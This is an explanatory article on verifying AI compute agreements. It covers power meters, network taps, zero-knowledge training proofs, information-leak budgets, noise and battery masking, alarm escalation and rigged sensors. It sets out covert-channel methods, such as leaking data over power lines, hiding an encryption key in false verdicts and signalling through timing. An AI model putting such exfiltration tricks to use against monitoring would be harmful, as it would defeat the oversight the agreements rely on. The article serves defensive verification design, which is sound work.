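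A power meter needs a different procedure because nobody can recompute a noisy physical reading exactly. The meter could send the same digital log to each side's computer in the facility. Both computers would run an agreed test, such as the five-minute search for a training rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, and compare results. At a site with both training and inference, they could also check the log against a confidential schedule of permitted runs. The verifier would learn whether undeclared training occurred without learning the step cadence of the declared runs.

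### Who has to trust what

In this design, each side relies on its own computers and checks what the other side's computers send out, so the two sides never have to trust the same chip. This matters because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The only parts both must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which they can inspect under a microscope.

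Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. Each side's trusted computer would give such chips the inputs but withhold the answer the operator declared, so a rigged chip could not just copy it.

The verifier still has to trust that no hidden cable bypasses the taps, and the operator has to trust that only the results leave the room where the verifier's computers work directly on model weights and customers' data. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a leak of even a few bits from this room could matter. The room may need only three racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data center.

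The facility's power cable is one of its weak points. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment in which software sent 1,000 bits per second along a power line by varying how hard a processor worked. At that rate, a 6,000-character description of a training method would leak in 48 seconds. Filters and deliberate noise on the line would slow such a leak, but how to power the facility securely remains an open question.

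Zero-knowledge proofs could make the facility unnecessary. Such a proof lets someone verify that a calculation gave a stated result without seeing the private data used in it. The working paper treated these proofs as a fallback because they take so much computing. Cankaya, who wrote it, later said that the proofs were closer to practical use than the draft had assumed, and that less invasive alternatives to network taps for capturing evidence also looked promising.

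In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that an operator commit to a model's design, data and starting weights before training, hash intermediate results during training, and prove that randomly chosen steps were correct. The design would stay private, unlike in earlier proof systems. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, compared with an earlier estimate of about 500,000-fold. Their figure excludes the cost of producing the proofs, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years. The scheme doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

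### How many bits leave the site

The size of a release limits how much it can reveal. The table gives that limit for one meter or tap over a year.

| What the verifier receives | Bits per year, at most |
|---|---|
| One 256-bit hash per second | 8 billion |
| Two 16-bit power readings per second | 1 billion |
| One 16-bit average every 15 minutes | 560,000 |
| One yes-or-no verdict every five minutes | 105,000 |
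| One 16-bit energy total per day | 5,800 |
| One yes-or-no verdict per week | 52 |

The actual leakage is usually far lower. Successive power readings resemble one another, their last digits are mostly noise, and much of the rest reflects cooling or facts the operator has already declared. Verdicts also carry less than one bit each when nearly all of them are the same. If 1 percent of the five-minute verdicts were alarms, a year of them would carry at most about 8,500 bits.

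Hashes take up the most bits in the table but should reveal almost nothing, as long as nobody can guess the records behind them. A 16-bit power reading has only 65,536 possible values, so a verifier could hash them all and see which one matched. To prevent this, the meter would have to mix in a secret random number from the operator or hash a long stretch of readings together. The number of hashes could also reveal the volume of traffic if a tap sent one per megabyte, and inside a training cluster that volume points to the model's size. Sending one hash per second regardless of traffic avoids this.

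A low limit does not guarantee safety either, because someone who controls the output can choose which bits to send. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long. If the verifier had already stolen an encrypted copy of a model, a rigged computer could send out the key in 256 false verdicts, which would take less than a day at one verdict every five minutes. The operator's computer would have to catch the false verdicts before they left.

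The timing of a verdict can carry information too. If a one-bit result could leave at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, its timing could carry almost ten more bits. The working paper's remedy is to pass all messages through equipment that the operator controls, which sends them on in batches or at random times. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can check that the operator changed nothing.

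Even an honest verdict can reveal too much if the question is badly chosen. A verdict every five minutes on whether a site is training would show when each run started, stopped and broke down. A weekly verdict on whether the site did anything undeclared would reveal none of this as long as the operator complied.

### Delay, noise, batteries and fixed questions

An agreement could combine verdicts with other controls, or use those controls where the two sides cannot build a secure facility.

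| Control | What it protects | What it costs verification |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Training dates and short-lived advantages | The verifier learns of a violation late |
| Added noise | Details visible only in short recordings | Quick tests stop working |
| Battery upstream of the chips | The rhythm of training steps | A meter beyond the battery can no longer find training by that rhythm |
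| Fixed reporting format | Everything outside the agreed questions | The verifier cannot adapt to new ways of cheating |
| Limit on follow-up questions | Details of lawful work after a false alarm | Some alarms remain unexplained |

Delaying disclosure works best for facts that lose their value on a known date. An operator could hand over hashes of its power readings immediately and the readings when it releases the model. The hashes would show whether it had edited the readings in the meantime. But the delay would also hold back evidence of a forbidden run, and it would do little to protect a training method that stays useful for years.

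The protection that noise gives depends on how long an observer can record. MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which says that a channel with a bandwidth of B hertz carries at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Two readings per second give a bandwidth of 1 Hz. Suppose the training rhythm typically moves a site's load by 1 megawatt, and the meter adds random errors of about 10 megawatts to each reading. The ratio uses the squares of these sizes, so it is 0.01, and the readings can carry at most about 450,000 bits a year about the load's fluctuations.

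That is less than the limit for 15-minute averages, but a regular rhythm takes few bits to describe. Five minutes of these readings would not show the rhythm, but an hour would show it clearly if it held steady. A patient rival would therefore still get the step time, while the verifier would lose its five-minute test. A monthly energy total would lose little accuracy, because the errors would average out to about 4 kilowatts over 30 days. Both sides would have to trust the source of the noise, since errors that were slightly negative on average would hide real energy use.

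A small battery can hide the training steps. To hold the hypothetical rack at its average of 110 kilowatts, the battery must supply 10 kilowatts during the four seconds of calculation in each step. That takes 11 watt-hours, less than a laptop battery stores. Hiding the start of a run takes much more storage. The hypothetical cluster's load rises from 4 to 14 megawatts when training begins, so delaying the visible rise by one day would take 240 megawatt-hours.

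The verifier could meter power between the battery and the chips, and have the facility release only verdicts from that meter. The battery would then hide the cadence from the grid operator and anyone else who could measure the site's supply, but the verifier could still test for training.

### What an alarm can force an operator to disclose

Any system that releases only verdicts is weakest when it raises an alarm, because a "fail" doesn't show what caused it. An operator whose faster software sets off an alarm may have to say what it changed and when, then show test results, and finally show the code. That would reveal more than the meter readings, which would have shown only that something had changed.

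Baker and colleagues describe how such an inquiry could escalate. The verifier first asks for clarification, then checks the suspicious site more intensively. If doubt remains, the tests in the facility could release more than a yes-or-no answer. The operator's own employees might then examine its declarations, and as a last resort, the verifier's staff would read the code. Baker and colleagues warn that releasing even a few kilobytes, far less than a terabyte of weights, could be enough to leak an algorithm.

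A one-page explanation of 6,000 characters contains 48,000 bits, the same number as 167 days of one-bit verdicts issued every five minutes. If a test raised three false alarms a day and the operator had to write a page explaining each one, the explanations would contain 500 times as many bits as the verdicts. The improved test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which would require about one page every two years. Reducing false alarms may therefore protect an operator more than slowing down the meter.

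A verifier could also provoke investigations on purpose by having its computer in the facility report a wrong result. The computers' results would not match, so no verdict would be released, and the missing verdict would itself convey one bit of information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes an agreed allowance for such faults, beyond which the verifier's equipment becomes suspect. But both sides could also get used to dismissing alarms as malfunctions, which would give a cheating operator an excuse.

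To begin an inquiry, the computers inside the facility could test a fresh sample and release only a second verdict. If questions remained, an AI auditor could read the private records and answer from a fixed list. The working paper cites a protocol called *Agentic Witnessing* that allows only "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", so each answer carries two bits. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

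Limiting the verifier to short answers is not enough if it may choose the questions freely. With ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, it could determine the size of any model between one billion and ten trillion parameters to within 1 percent. An agreement would have to fix in advance both the permitted questions and their number. The verifier would then have to decide how to respond to an alarm that the permitted questions could not explain. It could, for example, demand that the operator switch off the chips concerned.

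### A sensor that records more than agreed

All of this assumes that the equipment does only what the parties agreed. A meter that officially takes two readings per second might contain a converter that takes a million, along with memory to store them. An inspector who later took the meter away for repair could then retrieve the stored readings, even if the official output had been limited.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that the parties could develop the device jointly and use the same one in both countries. The operator would watch its manufacture and assembly, take some of the finished devices apart, and cap how much data each one sends. Tamper-evident seals would protect the device after installation. If the verifier delivered twenty meters, one of them rigged, and the operator dismantled ten at random, the operator would have an even chance of picking the rigged one. That might deter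 a verifier that could not risk being caught even once, but only if the operator could recognise the rigged part.

A filter made of coils and capacitors, placed between a power meter's current sensor and its digital converter, could block most changes faster than about 10 Hz. The signal from training steps would pass through, but most of the detail about the network's layers would never reach a chip that could store it. Both sides can inspect and test such a filter far more easily than a processor. MIRI notes that crude filters still let weak traces of fast signals through, so the parties would have to measure what remained. The filter would also limit the verifier, who could not later recover details that the meter had never recorded.
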